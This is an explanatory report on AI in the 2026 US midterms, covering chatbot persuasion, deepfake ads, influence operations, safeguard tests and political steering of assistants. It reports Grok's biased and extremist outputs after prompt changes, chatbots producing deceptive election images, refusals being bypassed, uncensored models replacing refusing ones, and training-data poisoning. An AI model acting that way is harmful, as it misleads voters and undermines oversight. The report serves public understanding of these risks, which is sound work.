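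But the experiment's assistant argued against each person's own view. A company that wanted a particular result would have its assistant argue the same side to everyone, and could gain nothing from users who already agreed. If half of its users already agreed, it might move 2,500 votes. One assistant might also reach less than half the electorate, since only about half of American adults use chatbots at all. On these assumptions, covert remarks would decide only extremely close contests. The true shift could be zero, or more than three times the estimate. A company could also use the same instruction in every contest at once, and some might be that close.

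### How often users bring up politics

An assistant has its best chance to persuade when the user raises politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with Claude, the company's own assistant, from the last full week of September. About 0.51% of them (some 1,275) were specifically about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% (25) asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

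By Election Day the share about elections or voting had risen roughly tenfold, to more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). An average week in September is therefore a poor guide to the days when people are filling in their ballots. Persuasion in those last days would also have little time to wear off.

Primaries have a similar but smaller effect. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Eight states with enough data held primaries in May, and the analysis compared them with 22 states that voted later. Politics rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% of conversations in the eight states and barely changed in the others. After allowing for the national trend, Free Systems estimates that a primary raised the share by about 20%. Eight states are a small sample, but only two of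 210 topics rose more than politics. The true effect may be larger, because Google searches for "primary election" in those states were already high in April.

The available figures look inconsistent until one sees what each of them counts.

| Data | What counts as political | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Free Systems, April–May | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% |
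| Velez and colleagues, August–September | The user mentions the midterms, a candidate or a ballot measure | 0.74% |
| Anthropic, late September | Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, late September | Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | Touches on politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | Specifically about elections or voting | More than 5% |

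A student's question about housing policy could fall under Anthropic's broad definition without being about an election. Differing definitions therefore probably account for most of the tenfold difference between Free Systems' 0.5% and Anthropic's 5.75%, rather than growing interest over the summer. Comparisons with 2024 are also rough. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that elections made up less than 0.5% of the use of Anthropic's products that year, and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Those figures include business use through other companies' software, while the 2026 figures cover only the consumer app.

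These percentages are shares of conversations, not voters. Suppose that 100 people each have 50 conversations with an assistant in a month, and eight of them ask about the election in one conversation each. Only 8 of the 5,000 conversations, or 0.16%, are then about the election, even though 8% of the people asked about it. A long session about a ballot also counts as one conversation, the same as a request for a recipe. Pew's finding that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms is therefore compatible with the tiny shares in Anthropic's data.

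Most of these data describe Claude, and people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok may behave differently. Google's report on how people use Gemini describes help with taxes and local licences, but Free Systems found it too coarse to isolate political questions.

### Judges, ballot measures and 61 candidates

Most people who discuss politics with Claude ask for information. Free Systems reports that in the data for April and May, nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. The pattern was similar in 2024. According to Anthropic, users asked for analysis or explanation in about two-thirds of election-related conversations during election week.

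Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in 2026 judicial races and ballot measures than in higher-profile contests. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Democrat in Corona, California, who felt overwhelmed by the 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which candidate best matched his values.

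The field experiment may underestimate an assistant's influence on choices like these. Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. That is plausible for a Senate race, but even someone who follows politics closely may know nothing about two candidates for a county court, and so have no existing attitude toward them. In the candidate and ballot experiments, the largest shifts came from people without strong views on a ballot measure about psychedelics. When someone asks about an obscure contest, the assistant can also make its argument openly and immediately, rather than waiting for a chance to slip it into a passing remark.

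An answer to a request for information can also influence a vote without recommending a candidate. If an assistant describes one candidate's record in detail and the other's in a sentence, the user may decide whom to support on that basis, and the exchange will still appear in the usage data as an explanation.

### Campaigns that have to find an audience

A company that runs an assistant already has people's attention, though seldom on politics. A campaign or foreign government that wants to use a chatbot has to attract people to it first. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), who studies AI and news at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods.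 The text costs almost nothing, but the cost of reaching people limits the saving to between a quarter and a half.

In an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also argues that people will discount what a chatbot tells them if they dislike the message, as they already do with politicians and news media. The survey experiments only partly support this, since opponents of a position often changed their views more than the average participant. But those participants had agreed to take part in the conversation, and people who distrust a chatbot can normally close the window.

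Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view for the research organisation Forethought. Linch estimates that AI's persuasive ability, taken broadly, is between that of an average person and an average professional, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the strong experimental results. This judgement rests on general impressions, and covert persuasion is designed to be hard to see.

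The same article describes a case in which AI did persuade people outside a paid survey. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, with comments written by GPT-4o. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of human users did. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. People come to that forum to have their opinions challenged, so the accounts did not have to win anyone's attention first.

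## What has AI-generated media done in elections?

Campaigns that cannot count on voters to start a conversation can put material in front of them instead, on television, in their feeds or over the phone. AI has made that material much easier to produce. In April 2026 a Republican super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, released an advertisement in which Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, outstays his welcome at a birthday party, stabs at a half-finished cake and pockets a noisemaker. The man in the video is a lifelike AI imitation of Brown. Campaigns can now make such videos quickly and cheaply, as Shuham (2026) reports in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*

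Software can also clone a voice from a short recording, and a language model can translate an article into a dozen languages or rewrite it fifty times. A model can also run a social media account and answer the people who reply to it, which older bots with prewritten messages could not do. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans.

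Reaching an audience is still the expensive part, as it is for campaigns that use chatbots.

### Fabricated recordings

Many people expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts feared a flood of deepfakes, realistic recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. That January, between 5,000 and 25,000 New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, but his win does not show how many people the call kept at home. The Federal Communications Commission has since banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*.

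Deepfakes also appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India and Indonesia, but the expected flood of them did not come. PolitiFact concludes that AI played no outsized role in spreading misinformation during the US election, and that bad actors mostly relied on older methods such as staged or misdescribed images. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI avatars to present the news to avoid government retaliation.

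American campaigns had held back from using AI-generated media partly because they feared a backlash from the press and the public, according to a November 2025 study that PolitiFact cites. That caution was already fading by October 2025, when the Republican committee for Senate races published an attack ad with a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Andrew Cuomo, who lost the race for mayor of New York to Zohran Mamdani, used AI-made ads against him, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that they drew widespread criticism.

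Spending on AI-made ads then rose steeply during the 2026 midterm campaign.

| Date in 2026 | AI-made ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | At least 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | More than 200 | More than $137 million |
| After the election | No count given | $187 million |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures, also from Wesleyan, appear in Walker (2026), *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*. The last row is a Poynter figure reported in Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the ads that Wesleyan had found by September, and Republican-affiliated groups sponsored 90%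 of those in Poynter's count.

Wesleyan's researchers find these ads through disclaimers, press reports and their own viewing. They catch obvious deepfakes, such as one that shows Barack Obama patting a candidate on the back, but miss subtler uses, as co-director Michael Franz explains in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. The true numbers are therefore higher, and some of the growth may come from people looking harder. The dollar figures also mostly reflect the price of showing the ads, which can be cheap to make. By September, the average was nearly half a million dollars per ad.

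Many of the ads were unlikely to fool anyone. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator. Others were easier to mistake for real footage. One showed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walking beside Mamdani and telling him "don't say affordable". Hochul never said this, and the walk never took place. The ad carried no disclaimer, and neither did 69% of the ads on Wesleyan's September list.

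James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most deepfaked politicians of the year. In March the Republican Senate committee released a video in which an AI-generated Talarico reads aloud posts that the real one had written. Every word is his, but AI generated the voice, pauses and facial expressions, so a viewer could remember a smirk he never made.

Talarico's campaign told PolitiFact that both his opponent Ken Paxton and special interests were using AI to distort his likeness for misleading attacks. Talarico won the seat, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. But it is impossible to tell from the results whether the ads worked, because the party that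 bought most of them was having a bad year. Without the ads, it might have lost by more, or by less if they put people off. To find out, a campaign would have to show an ad in some randomly chosen areas and not in others.

### News sites and invented reporters

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed's account does not establish how many people read the stories or whether they changed any votes.

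In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. Afterward, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This is good evidence that AI lets propagandists publish more without becoming less persuasive. The study does not show that the site gained influence, because the researchers gave participants the articles, whereas ordinary readers would have had to find them.

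A pro-Kremlin network known as "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of web domains with clumsy layouts and little traffic. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network exists mainly to feed the software that collects text for language models.

Automated news can also come from publishers who aren't propagandists. Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news outlet, investigated several local news sites that it suspected were run by bots. On one of them, at least three journalists had author pages listing stories they did not write, according to an extract published by Deck. Readers who can no longer tell whether a person reported their local news may be more likely to believe an invented correspondent.

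### Fake accounts

The best-studied network of fake accounts predates generative AI. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to their posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this research but add that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, so the operation could have partly succeeded without changing votes.

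By 2024, people were using language models to write some political posts. *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), by researchers at Clemson University, describes a network of at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times since January, largely in replies that supported Donald Trump and other Republicans. The researchers could not measure whether the posts changed any votes. The secret experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView remains the clearest sign that AI-run accounts can change minds outside a paid survey, though people go to that forum to debate.

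### The argument that supply is not the bottleneck

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that the internet already held far more false stories than anyone could read, and that most people see few of them. Those who see many tend to be strong partisans who seek them out and already agree with them. If demand limits how much misinformation people read, most of a tenfold increase in supply will go unread. Better-made fakes may not persuade many more people either, because a person who wants to believe a story will accept a crude picture with a false caption. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay looked again after the 2024 elections and still found little evidence of the predicted damage.

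Kapoor and Narayanan tested part of this argument by estimating what each deceptive item in their collection would have cost to make without AI. Most would have cost very little. An impersonator could have recorded a fake phone call, and anyone with photo-editing software could have altered a picture.

Some misinformation in the 2026 midterms did not need AI. On election day, thousands of accounts responded to reports of power outages and machine errors at polling places by speculating that they were deliberate, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*. The rumours died down after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. His statement appears to have mattered more than the quantity of material, although Open Measures did not set out to separate the two effects.

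The argument is weaker for paid advertising because it reaches people who did not seek it out. A campaign can show a deepfake of the governor to people watching a football game, and $187 million can buy many such viewers. Campaigns could always buy airtime for misleading ads, but AI changes what they can show for the money and how quickly they can replace an ad.

### Swarms that imitate public opinion

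Schroeder and colleagues worry about malicious AI swarms rather than the number or realism of individual fakes. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these agents. Because each account writes in its own style and on its own schedule, a swarm could escape detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.

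People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If forty members of a local forum separately say they no longer support a candidate, a reader may treat this as forty pieces of evidence, even though one operator runs all forty accounts. None of the forty has to be especially persuasive or say anything false. The agents could also take part in a community for months before mentioning politics, which would partly answer the objection about demand, since people would already be reading their posts. And they could test many versions of a message and keep whichever worked best.

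Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward engagement and do little to establish who is posting. They note that people may respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on professional journalism. They document the elements of a swarm and some early operations, but no case of a swarm changing an election.

Both sides could be right about different things. The research on low demand mostly concerns false stories that people recognise as political content, whereas a swarm would work through what looks like ordinary conversation. Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

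- **Who sees the accounts.** Platforms could give researchers data on everyone exposed to a network that they have removed. If most of the audience was already on the network's side, as in 2016, the demand argument would hold for AI-run accounts too.
- **Whether a false majority changes minds.** Researchers could build a test forum, tell participants that some accounts may be artificial, and randomly vary how many seemingly independent users take a position. They would then ask participants what they believe, and what they think others believe, several weeks later.
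- **What happens when the accounts disappear.** A platform could remove a network from some randomly chosen communities a few weeks before the rest and compare opinions in the two groups.

The networks that investigators catch are likely to be clumsier than the ones that go unnoticed, so the failure of the known networks does not rule out the possibility that others have succeeded.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

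Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. As the public learns that software can fabricate a recording, a politician caught on tape can more plausibly claim that the tape is fake. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport in Detroit. Other photographs and videos showed the same crowd. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts were concerned about the liar's dividend in the midterms.

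*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. For written reports, the false denial won back some support and worked better than an apology or silence. It largely failed when participants had seen video of the scandal.

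That is reassuring only if people continue to trust video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, and people who have since seen a fake video of a governor and a mayor walking together may be more likely to doubt real footage. An earlier experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), also suggests that fakes can increase doubt. They showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Obama, which was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them. That uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

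### Provenance marks and refusals

Developers have tried to make AI-generated images traceable. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes two marks that record where an image came from. SynthID, a Google technology, is an invisible watermark in the image itself that can survive a screenshot. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches signed information about the image's origin and can hold more detail than a watermark. OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks an image for either mark.

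A mark can show that an image came from a particular company's software, but an image without one is not necessarily genuine. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that, according to the tool's own guidance, determined users can remove the marks. A missing mark also doesn't help a voter judge whether a politician's denial is true.

Chatbots are poor substitutes for such marks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that all six chatbots in the first part refused to endorse false claims about election fraud, even under pressure. But every tool the researchers asked for deceptive images, video or audio produced something convincing. The fakes included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions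 of ineligible voters. Most chatbots then failed to recognise fakes, even when they had made the images themselves.

Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked. A fast version of ChatGPT removed a "fictional" watermark that the slower version would not remove. When the researchers repeated the tests in October, OpenAI had fixed this, and ChatGPT consistently drew cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud. But Gemini no longer added a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

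Anthropic's models do not generate images, audio or video, so its tests concern text and the running of campaigns. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test of 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. The legitimate requests matter because a model that refused everything would pass a test of harmful requests alone. By Anthropic's measurements, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one mistake.

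The models did less well in longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. An operator who made ten attempts, each with an independent 6% chance of success, would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts give Anthropic more chances to detect the operation through monitoring, which the test did not include.

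Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, two models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

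### What the tests leave out

Tests of this kind measure what a model agrees to do, not whether anyone would see or believe the results. They can also miss deception that happens outside the request. A campaign worker might reasonably ask for a letter from a nurse who is worried about hospital closures, then post thirty variations under thirty invented names.

The largest omission is open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers. A company that serves a model through its own website can watch for suspicious patterns, change the system prompt and close accounts. Once somebody else has the weights, the company can do none of these things, and that person can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Bernard notes that the rules for Meta's Llama models prohibit creating disinformation, but that Meta's statement on the 2026 elections gives no information about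 safeguards for those models.

The operators of the 686 accounts on X had already taken this route in 2024. According to the Clemson researchers, they began with OpenAI's models and later switched to Dolphin, a version of Llama 3 trained not to refuse requests. A company's refusal rate therefore measures how hard its own product is to misuse, but operators can switch to another. For open-weight models, Anthropic's test without safeguards is more relevant, because it shows roughly what a campaign could do with a model of that ability if nobody could stop it.

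## Who can steer what an assistant says about politics?

Anyone who can change ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok already has an audience, unlike an operator with a private copy of an open-weight model. The table lists the four main places to make such a change, with a rough guide to who has access to each, how soon a change affects users and how easily outsiders can see it.

| Point of control | Who can reach it | Time to take effect | Visibility from outside |
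|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, and anyone who publishes a great deal online | Months, until a new model comes out | Very low, since developers seldom release the text |
| Post-training | The developer's staff, or anyone who holds open weights | Days to weeks | Low, unless someone compares many answers |
| System prompt | Anyone with permission to edit it | Minutes | High if the company publishes it, otherwise patchy |
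| Retrieved sources | The developer, and anyone who can publish a web page | Hours to weeks | Fairly high if the assistant shows its links |

A government can get its material into the text that models are trained on by publishing it. Fortune (2026) describes a Nature paper in which researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for material from China's state-coordinated media and found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents. Several American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, reproduced distinctive phrases from such media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. This indicates that the models were trained on the material, but it does not by itself show that the material changed what they say about politics.

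Slant from post-training stays in the model wherever it runs. Naseh and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed censorship-like behaviour that persisted across languages and passed to smaller models derived from it. This suggests that the behaviour came from choices made in training, not only from a filter on DeepSeek's own service. But open weights let outsiders examine a model's internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek model and another in a Qwen model, and sets out 30 neutral questions for measuring how much each feature affects the model's answers.

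The system prompt is the quickest layer to change, and one person may be able to change it. Few companies publish theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their leading models, while xAI, the company behind Grok, had begun publishing its own.

The sources an assistant retrieves can determine its answer about candidates. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of 479 US races, three times per race, and told them not to hedge. Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time (IBTimes UK, *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, 2026), and GPT picked Democrats 97% of the time. Both figures leave out refusals, which made up 375 of Grok's 1,437 answers, according to the Taiwanese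 news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races.

Tapan Parikh, who led the study, concludes that Grok's searches determined its choices, whereas GPT had "mostly decided already" (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026). A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers. But the test changed the wording as well as the search setting, and it cannot show why Grok used those search terms. Convovo also used the developer interface, while the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question.

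### The Grok incidents

Grok is the best-documented case of a company changing its assistant's political answers, partly because Grok replies to posts publicly on X, the social network that Elon Musk owns. In February 2025, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump did. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change.

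Someone altered the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) reports that Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours that day. People who had asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog got replies about the killing of white farmers. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that there is no evidence that South Africa has organised or sponsored such killings. Musk had repeatedly promoted the claim of a "white genocide" there.

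Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern the same day, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). SpaceDaily reports that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to discuss the subject. That reply alone was weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent explanations of its own behaviour. But xAI then confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change violated its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It did not name the person.

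xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, tighten its reviews and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did publish prompts, and anyone could soon read a new set of instructions. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Users noticed a shift to the right, as Fortune (2025) reports. On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

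xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Its later apology blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had been active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that, by xAI's account, the old code made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X. The company also blamed a line telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, could not find that line anywhere in the history of the published prompts, as Willison explains in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Two months after xAI had promised openness, the public record was incomplete.

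Another problem appeared within days, in the newly released Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion, the model searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model did this because its reasoning took into account which company had made it. If so, the model could favour its owner's views without being instructed to. xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs.

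The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts that xAI had used. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a version sold to businesses without those instructions gave more neutral answers. These results are good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can shift an assistant's politics, though not always in the direction the company wants.

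By 2026, Musk and xAI were openly advertising Grok's politics, promoting Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" platform (Miller, 2026). In June, Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI. In the October study, every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that Convovo had not written and could not read. Parikh said they could be "hidden instructions", but they might equally be routine descriptions of the search tools.

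### Why people noticed so quickly

Users caught the crude changes within hours because Grok's replies were public and bizarre. They could post screenshots and compare them. If an assistant instead gave each person a slightly biased answer about taxes in a private conversation, users would have much less to compare. Velez and colleagues used this subtler approach in their field experiment, where it had little effect on opinions.

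A subtler change in Grok appeared in tests in April 2025, when it no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other adjustment on xAI's servers. Changes in what Grok found online could also explain it, and outsiders had no way to check. How quickly people discovered the May incident is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they would discover a more careful change.

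### State requirements on Chinese models

Governments can steer assistants by regulating the companies that run them. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or incites subversion. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS.

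In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM also fell within that range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

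Censored training text could produce some of these results without any order from the state. But Pan and Xu found that results differed much less between Chinese and English than between Chinese and American models. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is still the most likely explanation for much of the gap, since the regulator audits companies on these subjects.

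Chinese services also use filters outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive questions in three written forms to five services, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The services blocked some questions on arrival, some searches, and some answers after the model had begun writing them. In some cases, a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it. People who download the model avoid these filters, but not any restrictions trained into the model itself.

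### Official pressure in the United States

American officials have no comparable licensing power, but they can threaten companies or withhold business from them. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump unfavourably among recent presidents. Two First Amendment experts told Platformer that the companies were on solid legal ground. They pointed to *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 case about a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. But none of the companies publicly defended its right to give such answers. A company could adjust its model without a formal command, either to avoid a fight or to sell to a government that, as Brookings describes, has issued an order against "woke AI".

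Official complaints can also improve an assistant. Fernando (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* that Grok gave users wrong information about ballot deadlines in 2024, and that X changed the chatbot after several states objected. Anyone could check that complaint by looking up the deadlines. But a ranking of presidents depends on judgement, so an official who demands a different ranking is asking for a different opinion.

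### Campaigns that want better answers

Campaigns have no access to a company's prompts, so they try to influence the web pages that assistants find. Consultants call this answer-engine optimisation, a name based on the older practice of getting websites to rank well on Google. Operatives told NOTUS that candidates should state their background and positions in plain text and repeat them across platforms, because Gemini is said to rely more on YouTube and Grok on X. American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group, has begun publishing its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots can easily find. Six months before the 2026 midterms, though, most of the strategists NOTUS interviewed had given the subject little thought.

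Later that year the progressive organisation Run for Something launched CampSight, which questions chatbots as different kinds of voters might and advises candidates about their websites. Stocktonia reports the organisation's case study of Tom Steyer, who spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and came third. Chatbots had ranked him sixth on affordability, the cost of living and education funding. Run for Something presents those answers as one reason he lost. This evidence gives that claim little support, because he finished higher with voters than in the chatbots' rankings, and the same news coverage may have influenced both.

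Its finding about Mississippi is more persuasive. For a time, chatbots asked about the state's Senate race did not list the Democrat. Amanda Litman, a co-founder of Run for Something, blames a lack of well-structured information about the candidate, not censorship. A better website might fix such an omission, which would help voters as well as the campaign.

The same openness favours whoever publishes freely. Litman's team found that chatbots often omitted newspapers that charge for access or had sued AI companies. In Japan, Stanford APARC reports, the researchers Hall and Miyazaki found a model that drew on *Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and classified it as news media. They argue that this confusion directly affects voting recommendations. Newspapers may have good commercial reasons to keep AI companies out, but the party paper remains available to models when they do.

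### The Pravda network

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network may be a far larger attempt to influence what assistants retrieve. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and some cited Pravda sites as sources. According to Lawfare, an earlier NewsGuard audit found a similar rate, 31.75%, for stories linked to Storm-1516, a different Russian operation.

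Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their tests of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often while warning that the claims were disputed. The references were concentrated on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. Researchers call such a gap a data void. When someone asks about an obscure rumour, the only matching pages may be the ones where it originated.

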